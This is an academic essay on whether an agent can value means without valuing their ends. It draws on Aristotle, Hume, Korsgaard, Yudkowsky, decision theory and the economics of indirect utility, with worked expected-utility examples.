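# Whether an agent can value means without valuing the ends they serve

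## Means, ends and the question

An agent, meaning anything that has goals and acts on them, values a thing instrumentally when it wants the thing for what it expects the thing to bring about, and terminally when it wants the thing for its own sake. Philosophers since Plato have worked with some version of this distinction, and they have usually held that instrumental valuing depends on terminal valuing, so that nobody would want means if nobody wanted ends. This claim is harder to defend than it sounds, partly because it can mean several different things, and partly because people and animals sometimes keep pursuing a means after the end is gone.

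Suppose a woman sets her alarm for five in the morning to catch the first train. She wants the train because it gets her to the hospital for the start of visiting hours, and she wants to be there then so she can sit with her brother, who is a patient. If asked why she wants to sit with him, she may look puzzled, or she may say that a visit cheers him up, but she will soon run out of reasons. Whatever she wants for no further reason has terminal value for her, or "final value", as philosophers often write. The alarm and the train have instrumental value for her, and the alarm has no other kind.

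The outcome of a means is the state of affairs that the agent expects the means to produce. Decision theorists, who study how to choose under uncertainty, describe an agent's wants with a utility function: a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Suppose the woman gives 10 to an hour with her brother and 0 to missing him, and suppose the first train offers a 90 per cent chance of arriving in time and the second train 40 per cent. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the action:

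EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The first train scores 9 and the second scores 4, so she sets the alarm. These numbers measure how much she wants each outcome, but not whether she wants it for itself or for something it leads to.

People value some things both as means and for their own sake. In Book II of *The Republic*, Plato has Glaucon sort goods into three classes. The first contains harmless pleasures, which people welcome for their own sake though nothing follows from them. The second contains knowledge, sight and health, which people want both for themselves and for their results. The third contains physical training, nursing, practicing medicine and ways of making money, which people find disagreeable and would choose only for the reward. Sight is useful for crossing a road, but most people would still want it if they never had to cross one. So the fact that someone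 uses a thing as a means does not show that they value it only as a means.

### Where the wanting stops

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle arranged trades into chains of means and ends. Bridle-making serves riding, riding serves strategy, and strategy aims at victory; people pursue the lower ends for the sake of the higher. He argued that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". He gave wealth as an example of something that could not be the end of the chain, since it is "merely useful".

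The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the same point in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his enquiry into morals, by questioning an imaginary man. The man says he exercises to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. Hume thought the man could never give a reason for hating pain. The man may also say that he needs health for his work, and that he works for money, which is the instrument of pleasure. Hume thought it absurd to ask for a reason beyond pleasure.

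Both passages rely on a regress argument. A chain of things, each valued for the sake of the next, must go on forever, return to something already in it, or stop.

If a series of wants never ends, each want is explained by the next, but nothing explains the series as a whole. Such a series is logically possible, but expected utility makes it odd. Suppose the agent wants each item only for the next, which it has a nine in ten chance of producing. Each item must then be worth more to the agent than the one before, to make up for the risk, and the item 44 steps along must be worth over a hundred times as much as the first. If there is any limit to how much the agent can want a thing, every item in the series must be worth nothing to the agent.

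A more familiar case is a circle, in which each thing is valued as a means to the other. A man keeps his car to get to work and keeps his job to pay for the car. Suppose he wanted each only for the sake of the other, and each had a nine in ten chance of securing the other. The car would be worth 0.9 times as much as the job, and the job 0.9 times as much as the car. The car would then be worth 0.81 times its own value, which is possible only if that value is zero. If each were certain to secure the other, any value would fit, including zero, as long as both had the same one, so the circle alone gives him no reason to want either. He could lose both at once and, by his own standards, be no worse off. Real people do sometimes stay in such circles for years, but the calculation applies to an agent that works out each thing's value from what it now leads to, and people often don't do that.

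The remaining possibility is that the chain of ends stops, which Aristotle and Hume both took to mean that it reaches something the agent wants for itself. The American pragmatist John Dewey objected to fixed stopping places, holding that a thing is an end only relative to a situation and that, once reached, it becomes one of the conditions under which people address the next problem. This is a fair objection to any permanent list of ends. It is weaker against the regress argument, because a person in a given situation is still aiming at something that she is not then treating as a means.

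A more troublesome problem with the regress argument is that "stop" is ambiguous. A chain of answers can stop because the agent has reached something it wants for itself, or because the agent has forgotten what the thing was for or never knew. A clerk may file a form in triplicate without knowing why and without valuing the extra copies for themselves. So the argument shows that an agent must value something for itself if all its wants rest on present reasoning about consequences, but it may not apply to an agent whose wants have another origin.

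The argument also doesn't show that all chains stop at the same place. That doesn't follow from every chain stopping somewhere, just as every letter in a postman's sack can have an address without all the letters going to the same house. In Hume's example, though he doesn't stress this, the man's reasons for wanting health end in both pleasure and the avoidance of pain. It seems doubtful that Aristotle confuses the two claims, though readers have often accused him of it because he moves quickly from the need for a stopping place to talk of "the chief good". His sentence is conditional (*if* there is some end for whose sake we want everything else), and a few pages later he allows that there may be more than one final end. He gives separate grounds for putting happiness at the top. People choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness, but nobody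 chooses happiness for the sake of anything else.

### What an agent values and what is valuable

Much writing on the subject uses "intrinsic value" where the topic is terminal value, which causes confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives both "in itself" and "for its own sake" as customary glosses on intrinsic value. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, the moral philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1996) argued that philosophers who talk this way conflate two distinctions. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns whether a thing has its goodness in itself or gets it from another source. The distinction between ends and means concerns whether someone values a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, sums up the difference as one between the ways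 things have value and the ways we value things.

People can value a thing terminally even though its value is extrinsic, as Kant's account of happiness shows. People always want happiness for itself, but Kant thought it good only when it accompanies a good will, so its goodness depends on something outside it. On the older view this was impossible, because valuing a thing for its own sake just meant valuing it for its internal properties. In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen name Korsgaard among several philosophers who reject that view and hold that some final values are not intrinsic.

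Langton accepts Korsgaard's separation but makes two corrections. The first is that valuing a thing instrumentally means valuing it for its *effects*, which is narrower than valuing it for the sake of something else. In her example, a man called Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, but he does not value it as a means, because the ring is not a tool for producing the marriage. The second is that things can be useful while no one values them as useful. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered what it could do.

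The penicillin example also shows the difference between what is valuable and what an agent values. In Langton's examples, a child may love a worthless teddy bear for its own sake, and a philistine may own a Picasso and care only that it impresses his friends. Reasons and motives differ in a similar way. A reason counts in favour of an action whether or not it moves the agent, so a patient who shrugs off a prescription may still have a reason to take the pills. The question of whether means can matter without ends could therefore be about usefulness and reasons, which may exist whatever anybody feels, or about what goes on in the agent, which is the subject of most of the dispute.

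How far the two questions can be kept apart depends on one's theory of value. Korsgaard, in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, calls a theory subjectivist if it identifies good ends by reference to a psychological state such as pleasure or desire. Her example of an objectivist is G. E. Moore, who thought an end's goodness was a property it has whether or not anyone cares about it. A subjectivist will expect facts about what agents want to settle a good deal about what is valuable, and Moore would not. "Good for" also has a loose sense that involves no valuing at all. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, gives the example that cleaning the filter is good for an air conditioner. The air conditioner does not want a clean filter, so the fact that something helps a thing work does not by itself show that the thing values anything.

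### Three questions in one

Even with the question confined to what agents value, "can there be means without ends?" covers three questions, and the answers need not agree.

Someone may be asking whether an agent could value some things instrumentally while valuing nothing at all terminally. The regress argument implies that it could not, at least if the agent derives all its wants from what it now expects to follow.

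The question may instead be whether an agent can pursue a particular means without caring about its outcome. Hume held that if the end were totally indifferent to us, "we should feel the same indifference towards the means." He was explaining why people praise useful conduct. Usefulness is only a tendency towards some end, so knowing that an act is useful makes people approve of it only if they also care about the end. Yet a removal man will carry a piano up four flights of stairs without caring whether anybody ever plays it. He cares about other things, including his wages, so he is not an example of an agent without terminal values. Whether he is a counterexample to Hume depends on whether we count the outcome of the carrying as the piano being in the flat or as his getting paid.

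A further question is whether an agent without affect (felt pleasure, displeasure or emotion) could value things, as means or as ends. Hume combined this question with the regress argument. He wrote that something must be desirable on its own account, and added in the same sentence that it is so because of its "immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment and affection". The first claim concerns the structure of wanting and follows from the regress argument, if that argument works. The second concerns what wanting consists of, and no regress argument could establish it. For all the regress shows, a conscious being with no feelings might have an orderly set of goals with a final goal at the end of every chain. Hume separately argued that the understanding, being "cool and disengaged", supplies no motive and only directs an impulse that comes from appetite or inclination. Anyone who thinks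 an unfeeling agent could have goals has to explain where its impulse comes from.

### The dependence test

We can find out how an agent values a means by taking away the outcome, or the means' power to produce it, and seeing whether the agent still wants the means. Suppose the hospital discharged the brother last night, or the railway has cancelled the first train. If the woman hears the news and turns off the alarm, she valued the early start instrumentally. If she still gets up at five, she also wanted the early start for some other reason, or for itself.

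Aristotle relied on this idea when he said that we choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for themselves, because "if nothing resulted from them we should still choose each of them". Glaucon applied it to justice. He imagined a ring that makes its wearer invisible, able to steal and kill without being caught, and predicted that no one who had it would stay just. Later he described a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be wicked, and who is whipped, racked and impaled for it. Glaucon reasoned that as long as the man has a good name, nobody can tell whether he is just for the sake of justice or for the honours. Glaucon also asked whether this man is happier than an unjust man with a spotless reputation, which is a question about what justice is worth. The man's conduct on the rack could show that he values justice terminally, but not that he is right to.

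Philosophers use a different test, the isolation test, for the worth of a thing. Thomas Hurka, in *value theory* (2014), describes a strict view on which one tests for intrinsic value by asking whether a universe containing only the state in question would be good. In the dependence test, one changes only the outcome or the causal link, leaves the rest of the world in place, and observes how the agent responds. Happiness as Kant describes it passes the dependence test, because people want it whatever it leads to, but fails the isolation test, because it is not good without a good will.

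For the test to work, the agent has to know about the change. A woman who has not heard that the train is cancelled will get up at five whatever she values. The change also has to remove an outcome, something the agent expected the act or object to produce. If Rudolph's marriage turned out to be void, he might throw the ring in a drawer, but that would not make the ring a tool, because he never expected it to produce the marriage. Finally, the change has to remove every outcome the agent has in view. If the pain of sickness were cured, Hume's man would go on exercising because he still needs his health for work, and an observer who knew only about the pain would wrongly conclude that he loved exercise for itself.

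If the agent still wants the means after it stops working, but wants it less, the agent probably values it both for itself and for what it brings about, as with Plato's middle class of goods. If the agent wants it as much as before, terminal value is one of several possible explanations. The agent may have an outcome in mind that the observer has missed, or may be acting from a habit that has not yet adjusted. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how long the behaviour continued, whether the agent had a chance to learn that the means no longer works, and, if the agent can speak, what it says it is doing.

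## A trip to the shop for chocolate: how a planner values its steps

A man wants chocolate, and the supermarket a mile down the road sells it. He can get there if he drives, drive if he gets into the car, and get into the car if he has his keys, so he puts the keys in his pocket. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop. He takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza by phone. The example opens *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality. It tests whether a whole chain of means depends on its end for its value. The news makes the drive, the car and the keys pointless all at once, but the man still wants chocolate.

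Yudkowsky thinks people are good at telling ends from means in practice but get confused when they theorise about it. He partly blames the word "want", which English speakers use both for saving a sister's life and for giving her penicillin. Wanting something terminally, or for its own sake, does not mean wanting it whatever the consequences. A man who terminally wants his sister to live would still not save her if doing so would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth.

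So Yudkowsky sets English aside and describes a decision system with four parts. It has a list of outcomes (the sister lives, or she dies) and a list of actions (give her penicillin, or don't). It has a utility function, which gives 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. And it has a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome given each action: with penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it 0.3. The system picks the action with the highest expected utility:

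EU(penicillin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(no penicillin) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

The black hole is no longer a problem, because her recovery followed by the end of the Earth is a different outcome from her recovery alone, and the utility function can give it a different number.

### Utility and expected utility

In this system, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility. Both are numbers, but they measure different things. If the penicillin turned out to be chalk, the expected utility of giving it would fall from 0.9 to 0.3, while the utility of the sister surviving would still be 1.

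Yudkowsky uses the difference between utility and expected utility to argue against the old claim that everyone is selfish. In his example, a philosopher claims that a mother helps her son only because believing he is well makes her happy. Someone objects that she might die pushing him out of the path of a truck, which would not make her happy. The philosopher replies that she must still have attached a feeling of importance to that decision. His original claim, that the only outcomes she cares about are her own states of mind, was about utilities. His reply is about expected utility and means only that she rated this action above the others. That is true of anyone who chooses anything, so it cannot show that she was selfish.

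A more careful philosopher could avoid this mistake by saying that the mother foresaw decades of grief if she stood still, gave them a utility of −5 against 0 for being dead, and jumped to escape them. This is a claim about outcomes, and it may be true of some people. To test it, suppose she could instead take a pill that would make her certain, for the rest of her life, that the boy was safe. If she would refuse the pill and jump, she wanted her son to live, not just to believe that he was alive. She has to imagine this outcome in order to choose it, and the imagining happens in her head, but it is about her son being alive.

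### Where the steps get their value

The four-part system leaves out intermediate steps, such as those involving keys and car doors, because its actions lead directly to outcomes. For example, throwing a rock at an apple tree leads, with some probability, to an apple on the ground, but the system doesn't represent the rock's flight or the stalk breaking. An agent built this way has terminal values, which are in its utility function, but no instrumental values. This doesn't settle whether an agent can value means without valuing the ends they serve.

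This takes more computation, because the system treats every complete series of steps as a separate action. Ten steps with ten options at each make ten billion plans. If one option at the first step is for the agent to shoot itself in the foot, a billion plans begin that way, and the system evaluates them all. A human planner would reject that first step without considering the plans that begin with it.

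To plan as people do, an agent needs to know how events lead to other events. If being at the shop usually leads to chocolate, however one got there, the man can settle on being at the shop and then look for a way to get there. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to him, the shop has it with probability 0.9, and the drive succeeds with probability 0.95:

Being at the shop = 0.9 × 10 = 9

Driving = 0.95 × 9 = 8.55

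If he cannot drive without the keys and the car always starts with them, having the keys is also worth 8.55. The news on the radio changes the 0.9 to 0, so being at the shop, driving and having the keys all become worth 0, but the 10 does not change.

Now suppose that a phone call gets him a chocolate pizza with probability 0.8, and that he likes it just as much. The call is worth 8, less than the 8.55 for driving, which explains why he reached for his keys first and phoned only after the news. The 8.55 compares driving with an evening without chocolate. If he had lost his keys before the earthquake, he would have been only 0.55 worse off, because he could have phoned. An instrumental value therefore depends on the alternatives as well as on the end. Yudkowsky (2001) makes the comparison with the alternative explicit in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length proposal for designing an artificial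 mind's goals. In his example, an event scores 23.75 and its absence scores 8.94, so the event is worth the difference, 14.81, and anything with an 83 per cent chance of bringing it about is worth 12.29.

The value a planner gives a step also depends on its beliefs, true or false. As Yudkowsky points out, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. If it learns that water makes sponges wet, it will use water instead, but its terminal value will not change.

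### Counting the same value twice

A man who drives to the shop and eats his chocolate has gained 10, the value of the chocolate. The 8.55 assigned to the drive was only the prospect of that 10, discounted for the risk of failure, so adding the two to get 18.55 counts the same chocolate twice. Counting the keys and the arrival as well would bring the total to 36.10, and listing the car door and the seat belt as separate steps would raise it further, without getting him any more chocolate. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online reference work, explains the mistake. One can usually judge an event's terminal value by looking at that event alone, but its instrumental value depends on what comes later, so a sum of instrumental values may count the same later good several times.

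Some values can legitimately be added because they come from different sources. If the man enjoys driving and values the drive itself at 2, then setting off is worth 10.55 to him, with 8.55 coming from the chocolate and 2 from the drive. When the chocolate is gone, setting off is still worth 2.

Double counting can be ruinous for an agent that can linger at an intermediate step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that moves between three states. It spends most of its time in a waiting state, where it receives no reward. From there it can reach an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 for each time step it stays. It can then go on to the goal, where it receives a large reward and returns to the waiting state. Suppose the large reward is 100 and the wait averages 100 time steps. An agent that keeps going round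 gains 99 every 102 time steps, or about 0.97 per time step.

Now suppose that whoever wrote down the agent's rewards gave the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because it leads to the goal. By these figures the agent earns 5 a step if it stays in the intermediate state and only about 1 a step if it goes round. So it stays there for good. By the true figures it loses 1 at every step, which is the worst result possible. The general form of the mistake is a reward that mixes what a state is worth in itself, r, with V, which measures how much reward the agent can expect from that state onwards:

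mistaken reward = (1 − β) × r + β × V

The fraction β is the degree of the mix-up. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small β is, the agent ends up with the worst result if the reward at the goal is large enough and the wait is long enough. The proof covers only this three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely return to the goal but can easily stay at the means. The same mistake might not harm a man who stops at each step only once on his way to the chocolate.

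Anyone who has to infer what people want from what they choose can easily make this mistake. In another of the paper's examples, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that assumes she chose them for their taste will cook her more vegetables, when she might have preferred a healthier ice cream.

### When the shortcut fails

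An instrumental value saves the planner from working out every plan from start to finish. When the man took this shortcut by multiplying 0.95 by 9, he assumed that his chance of finding chocolate once he was at the shop did not depend on how he had got there. This is usually true, but when it is false, the multiplication gives the wrong answer.

In Yudkowsky's essay, the man wants to be inside his car because that leads to the shop. He could get in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. If he passed the value of being in the car back to whatever gets him in, the steam shovel would score 8.55, the same as the key. But using it would wreck the car, so his chance of reaching the shop would be 0, and so would the value of the steam shovel. *Creating Friendly AI* states the general rule that most instances of C may lead to B, and most instances of B to A, while no instance of C leads to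 A. A sensible planner then drops the saved figure and works out the plan from start to finish. An agent that keeps using a saved figure after the facts have changed can behave as though it valued the means for its own sake.

Some people mistakenly argue that a creature which cared only about spreading its genes would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake. Yudkowsky replies that, by the same reasoning, people would be stuck outside their cars unless they had a terminal value for opening car doors. The creature would eat because it would leave no descendants if it starved.

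Other means are instrumental even when they seem useless on the day. Some people leave for the airport half an hour early even when the roads are clear, because they cannot foresee every delay, such as a twisted ankle in the terminal, and missing the flight would lose them much more time than waiting for it. If there is a one in twenty chance of a delay that the extra half hour would absorb, and a missed flight would lose a traveller twenty hours, then leaving early takes half an hour and saves an hour on average. He values the habit for its results over many trips. Removing its visible use on one trip does not remove those results, so an observer who applies the dependence test to that trip might wrongly conclude that he values being early for itself.

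### Cleanly causal goal systems

Yudkowsky called a goal system "cleanly causal" if one can describe it completely by listing its decisions, its beliefs and its supergoals, his word for terminal values. In such a system, wanting the keys is just believing that they lead to something the system wants for its own sake. If the system stops believing this, it stops wanting the keys. A useless goal therefore never competes with the supergoals, so the man whose chocolate is gone has no urge to keep hold of his keys. With enough computing power, the system could do without intermediate goals and judge every action directly by how far it serves the supergoals.

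The regress argument applies in full to an agent of this kind, because if nothing has terminal value for it, every step is worth 0. The argument applies to people only as far as they are cleanly causal, and Yudkowsky did not think they were. He proposed the cleanly causal goal system as an ideal for artificial minds. He wrote that the phrase "godawful mess" came to mind for the human goal system, and that its supergoals might be a person's stated philosophy, their emotions, or pain and pleasure, depending on how one looks at it.

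### Baking a cake without breaking the eggs

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, argue that instrumental and terminal goals differ in what they permit. They imagine someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, it doesn't matter to the baker if the oven melts or the leftover eggs smash on the floor. Before the cake is done, the baker finds that there is no cocoa powder and goes out to get some. At this stage a melted oven or broken eggs would matter, because they would stop the cake from being made. The goal of getting cocoa therefore has unstated limits, which protect everything else the cake needs.

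A planner that scores actions by their final outcomes respects these limits automatically. Suppose a cake is worth 10 and needs both cocoa and eggs. A dash to the shop gets the cocoa with probability 0.99 but breaks the eggs half the time, while a careful trip gets it with probability 0.9 and leaves the eggs whole. The dash is more likely to get the cocoa, but its expected value is 4.95 once the cake is counted, compared with 9 for the careful trip, so a planner that chooses the dash is treating cocoa as an end.

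Wentworth and Lorell next consider a restaurant chef who bakes the cake only so that the restaurant will prosper. The chef does not know what customers will order tomorrow, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients that any dish might need. It also makes sense to put the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Clean plates, free counter space and money help with almost any dish, so the chef will try to keep them available to the rest of the kitchen. Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether a mind needs a terminal goal at all. Perhaps one could build an artificial agent whose highest goals were all instrumental. Such an agent would keep out of everyone's way and leave useful things within reach, whatever anyone was trying to do.

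One reader who commented on the essay noted that a planner can check its steps against the destination only if it has one. Wentworth replied that the same limits might apply under so many different terminal goals that an agent could follow them without knowing which goal they served. This may be true of some limits, but the kitchen example suggests it is not true of all. Another reader said that the chef's care for the kitchen does little to keep it liveable for cockroaches. A third pointed out that, to succeed, a restaurant sometimes has to close for renovation, which makes every chef's immediate task impossible. The limits seem to hold only as far as the goal behind them requires.

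An agent could still follow such limits after losing the goal they came from, as a retired chef might go on wiping counters. But if it keeps plates clean for other people's projects, whatever the consequences for itself, then helping with those projects has become its terminal value. If it does not care about those projects either, it has no reason to prefer clean plates to dirty ones. One reader of the essay pictured goals as points joined by arrows and suggested that an agent without terminal goals would need a diagram made entirely of loops. Nothing in such a diagram would make any goal worth more than zero, which is also the problem for the man who keeps his car for his job and his job for his car.

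### Doubts about the roots

The picture so far is a tree of values, with terminal values at the root. Dewey thought that people misdescribe their own conduct when they separate ends from means in this way. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat, and from then on they build houses and burn them down whenever they want pork. Dewey argued that this would not be absurd if the value of roast pork had nothing to do with how people get it.

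The decision system is compatible with most of this. Its outcomes are whole courses of events, so "pork and a house" is one outcome and "pork and a heap of ashes" another. Pork is then one of several considerations in how the agent ranks total outcomes, rather than *the* end. In principle these outcomes have no natural boundary. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the sister will pass some of the penicillin into the sewers, where it may encourage resistant bacteria, and that hardly anyone thinks of this when deciding to treat her. In practice people value a few things as though the rest of the future did not bear on them. This is a fair description of human terminal values, which are therefore rougher than the mathematics suggests but are still not means.

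Another objection is that wants may form a network with no root. A woman wants to learn Italian and to please her Italian grandmother. She thinks learning Italian would please her grandmother, so it looks like a means. Then she finds out that her grandmother doesn't care whether she speaks it, and she still wants to do both. The case shows that a causal link between two wants need not put one above the other. But each want survives the loss of the link, so each has some terminal value for her, and the network has two roots. If the network had no roots, she would lose interest in everything once all the links were cut.

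Critics of the distinction make a stronger point when they say that people often call a value terminal because they have not thought about it enough. Yudkowsky agrees that this happens. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that reducing crime is itself a means to people being alive and happy. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can list their own terminal values with confidence.

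A more recent doubt concerns how goals develop. Suppose a man takes up running to sleep better. He joins a running club, makes his friends there, and moves to a flat near the track. Running would now be very hard to give up, and his later goals depend on it. Some critics conclude that the labels "instrumental" and "terminal" add nothing, because we can fully describe him by saying which of his goals influence the others and which he could most easily replace. But a goal can be hard to replace either because other things depend on it or because the person values it for itself. Suppose cycling would give him the same sleep and the same friends, and would suit the flat just as well. If he would switch without regret, running mattered to him because of what depended on it, whereas if he would miss it, he had come to value it for itself. He may never find out which is true, since such a close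 substitute is seldom available, but the two cases are still different.

### Stopping points in chess

The most direct challenge to terminal value came from a reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who compared planning to the way a chess program chooses a move. The program looks some number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards. The last positions are terminal only because the program stopped calculating there. The reader suggested that people are in the same situation, except that their game never ends, so a "terminal value" would be the point at which someone stopped asking what came next.

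Another reader replied that for a chess-playing agent only wins, losses and draws have terminal value. The program still has to score other positions. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did this by counting pieces and checking strategic features, because even a billion moves a second would not be enough to follow every line to the end of the game. But pieces have value in chess only as a way of winning.

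Searching further ahead shows the difference. Suppose a chess program looks six moves ahead, finds itself a queen up, and scores the position highly. If it then looks eight moves ahead and finds that taking the queen lets its opponent force checkmate, it lowers the score. The score was an estimate of the chance of winning, which further search can always correct. The program's high score for checkmate doesn't depend on anything good following, so no further search could show that it was too high. The same program will give up its own queen if it finds that doing so forces a win, whereas a program that valued queens for their own sake might refuse. The two programs could play identically when searching six moves ahead but would play differently when searching eight.

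A terminal value comes last in the order of reasons, not in time, so it doesn't matter that human life has no final position. Chess happens to award its points only at the end, but a man can enjoy his chocolate on Tuesday, and nothing that happens later changes the fact that he enjoyed it. Unlike the chess program, though, he has no rulebook that states in advance what counts as winning. He may have believed all his life that he wanted chocolate for its own sake, then discover, after more thought or after eating a bar in better company, that he had mostly wanted cheering up.

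## Wealth, and what it is worth when there is nothing to buy

The man had no use for his car keys once one shop ran out of one thing. Money rarely becomes useless that way, because its owner can spend it on something else. People who work hard for money often cannot say what they want it for. Philosophers have nevertheless used wealth as a standard example of something worth having only for what it leads to.

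In *Politics*, Aristotle says that a shoe's owner can wear it or trade it. Both are uses of the shoe, but shoemakers do not make shoes for barter. He thought exchange began because some people had too much of a thing and others too little. Goods were awkward to carry between countries, so traders agreed to accept iron or silver, at first by weight and later with a stamp that made weighing unnecessary. Then people learned to profit from exchange itself, and many came to think that riches were just a quantity of coin.

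Aristotle reports that others called coin a "mere sham" because it has value only by convention and becomes worthless if the people who use it switch to something else. They also argued that coin could not be wealth, since a man could have plenty of it and still starve. Their example was Midas, whose prayer in the fable turned everything set before him into gold. Aristotle thought they were right to look for a better idea of wealth than a pile of coin.

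A change of currency and Midas's prayer spoil wealth in different ways. The change of currency stops the money from buying anything. Midas could presumably still find people to take his gold, but any loaf he bought with it would turn to gold before he could eat it. In both cases the owner is as hungry as before, but his wealth can no longer feed him. Wealth can also lose its point because the owner wants nothing he could buy with it.

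Aristotle also thought that ends determine how much wealth it makes sense to want. Doctors set no limit to the health they aim at, but they need only limited means, since "the end is always the limit". A household manager wants wealth as provisions, so he can have enough of it. A money-maker who treats accumulation as the end can never have enough, and he may turn courage or medical skill into ways of getting more. Aristotle blamed the confusion partly on both men using the same instrument, wealth. He also described people who want unlimited means because their desires are unlimited. If their desires really have no limit, it is consistent of them to want money without limit, so Aristotle objects to the desires rather than to a confusion of means with ends.

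Francis Hutcheson, who taught moral philosophy in Glasgow in the eighteenth century, judged the love of money less harshly. He listed five kinds of original desire: for the pleasures of the senses, for the pleasures of the imagination, for other people's happiness, for virtue and for honour. Anyone who has such desires and can reason about causes will also form "secondary desires" for whatever seems useful in satisfying them. The strength of a secondary desire depends on the strength of the original ones and on how useful the thing seems. Wealth and power help satisfy all the original desires, so nearly everyone wants them.

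Hutcheson thought it foolish to infer from this that human nature is selfish, because money is as useful for helping others as for pleasing oneself. Knowing that someone wants money therefore tells us very little about what they ultimately want. His rule about strength is roughly right, but it leaves out how much money the person already has.

### The most that money can get

Economists measure the value of a sum of money by the highest utility its owner can reach by spending it at current prices. They call this the indirect utility function. Autor (2016), in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes for economics students at MIT, contrasts it with direct utility, which comes from consuming the goods themselves. In symbols:

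V(prices, wealth) = the maximum of u(goods), where the goods cost no more than the wealth

Suppose a woman cares only about books and concerts, and each costs 1. If she has x books and y concerts, her utility is

u = a ln x + b ln y

where a and b measure how much she cares about each, and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra book worth less to her than the one before. One more book adds about a/x to her utility, and one more concert adds about b/y. If a book added more than a concert, she could do better by giving up a concert to buy a book. At the best split the two are therefore equal, so a/x = b/y. If she has wealth w and spends all of it, then x + y = w, which gives:

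x = a × w / (a + b)

y = b × w / (a + b)

V(w) = (a + b) × ln w + a constant

value of one more unit of wealth ≈ (a + b) / w

Let a be 1, b be 3 and her wealth be 100. She buys 25 books and 75 concerts, and one more unit of money is worth 4/100, or 0.04, whether she spends it on a book (1/25) or a concert (3/75). This is the sum of the weights divided by her wealth, and the University of Wisconsin's *Lecture 10* derives the same rule for three goods.

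Now suppose she loses interest in concerts, so that b falls to 0. She spends the whole 100 on books, and another unit of money is worth only 0.01 to her, a quarter of what it was worth before, although it would still buy the same things. If she loses interest in books as well, V is 0 however rich she is, so more money would be worth nothing to her.

Her money can lose its value in the same way if her tastes stay the same but the shops close. Suppose she still loves concerts and has ten tickets, but the box office has closed for good. She will spend her 100 on books, and another unit of money will be worth 0.01. If the bookshop closes too, and she can buy nothing else, another unit will be worth nothing, though she wants books and concerts as much as ever. Someone who knew only how hard she was willing to work for money could not tell whether her interests had faded or the shops had closed.

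The figure of 0.04 means little by itself. Autor points out that the scale of utility is arbitrary, so doubling all her utilities would double the figure without changing anything she does. Comparing 0.04 with 0.01 makes sense only if we keep her liking for books fixed on one scale. The zero does not depend on the scale, because if more money cannot get her anything she prefers to what she has, changing the units will not make it useful.

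*Chapter 3. Classical Demand Theory*, a set of graduate lecture notes, gives the general result that extra wealth has no value to someone whose budget does not limit what she chooses. If the woman wanted exactly 30 books and 40 concerts, for example, she would have 30 units left over and no use for another. Textbooks often treat more wealth as always better. The University of Wisconsin notes derive this from local non-satiation, the assumption that however much a consumer has, she would prefer some slightly different set of goods, but people may not be like that.

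Aristotle's household manager can have enough money. The woman with logarithmic utility never can, because another unit always has some value to her, even if it is only 0.004 at a wealth of 1,000. Whether someone can have enough money therefore depends on whether their other wants can be fully satisfied.

### Wanting money with no purchase in view

People often want money without any idea of what they will buy with it. They need not want it for itself, because money lets them put off choosing. Suppose a woman can have either a theatre voucher for Saturday or the same amount in cash. She thinks she is equally likely to be in the mood for a play or for dinner out. Whichever she fancies on the night will be worth 10 to her, and the other 2.

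Voucher = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

Cash = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10

The cash is worth 4 more because she can wait to see what she wants. If she were already sure she would want the play, the voucher would be worth as much as the cash. If she were sure she would want nothing on Saturday or afterwards, and had nobody to give the money to, the cash would be worth nothing.

Money can also serve wants that its owner does not have yet. A student may save for his fifties with no idea whether he will then want a boat, a large garden or a good lawyer. This makes sense if he cares now whether his later wants are met, and that concern is an end he already has. If he doesn't care, he has no reason to save, though at fifty he may wish he had. It is harder to say whether the usefulness of resources for almost any goal would give a mind with no goals a reason to gather them.

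The dependence test is hard to apply to wealth because money can buy so many things. Suppose a man cares equally about a thousand kinds of goods, each in the way that the woman cares about books. Another unit of wealth is worth 1,000/w to him. If he loses interest in one kind, it is worth 999/w, which is 0.1 per cent less. He would go on working almost as hard, just as Hume's man would go on exercising after losing one of his two reasons. More money would be worth nothing to him only if he lost interest in all thousand kinds.

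### A figure that saves calculation

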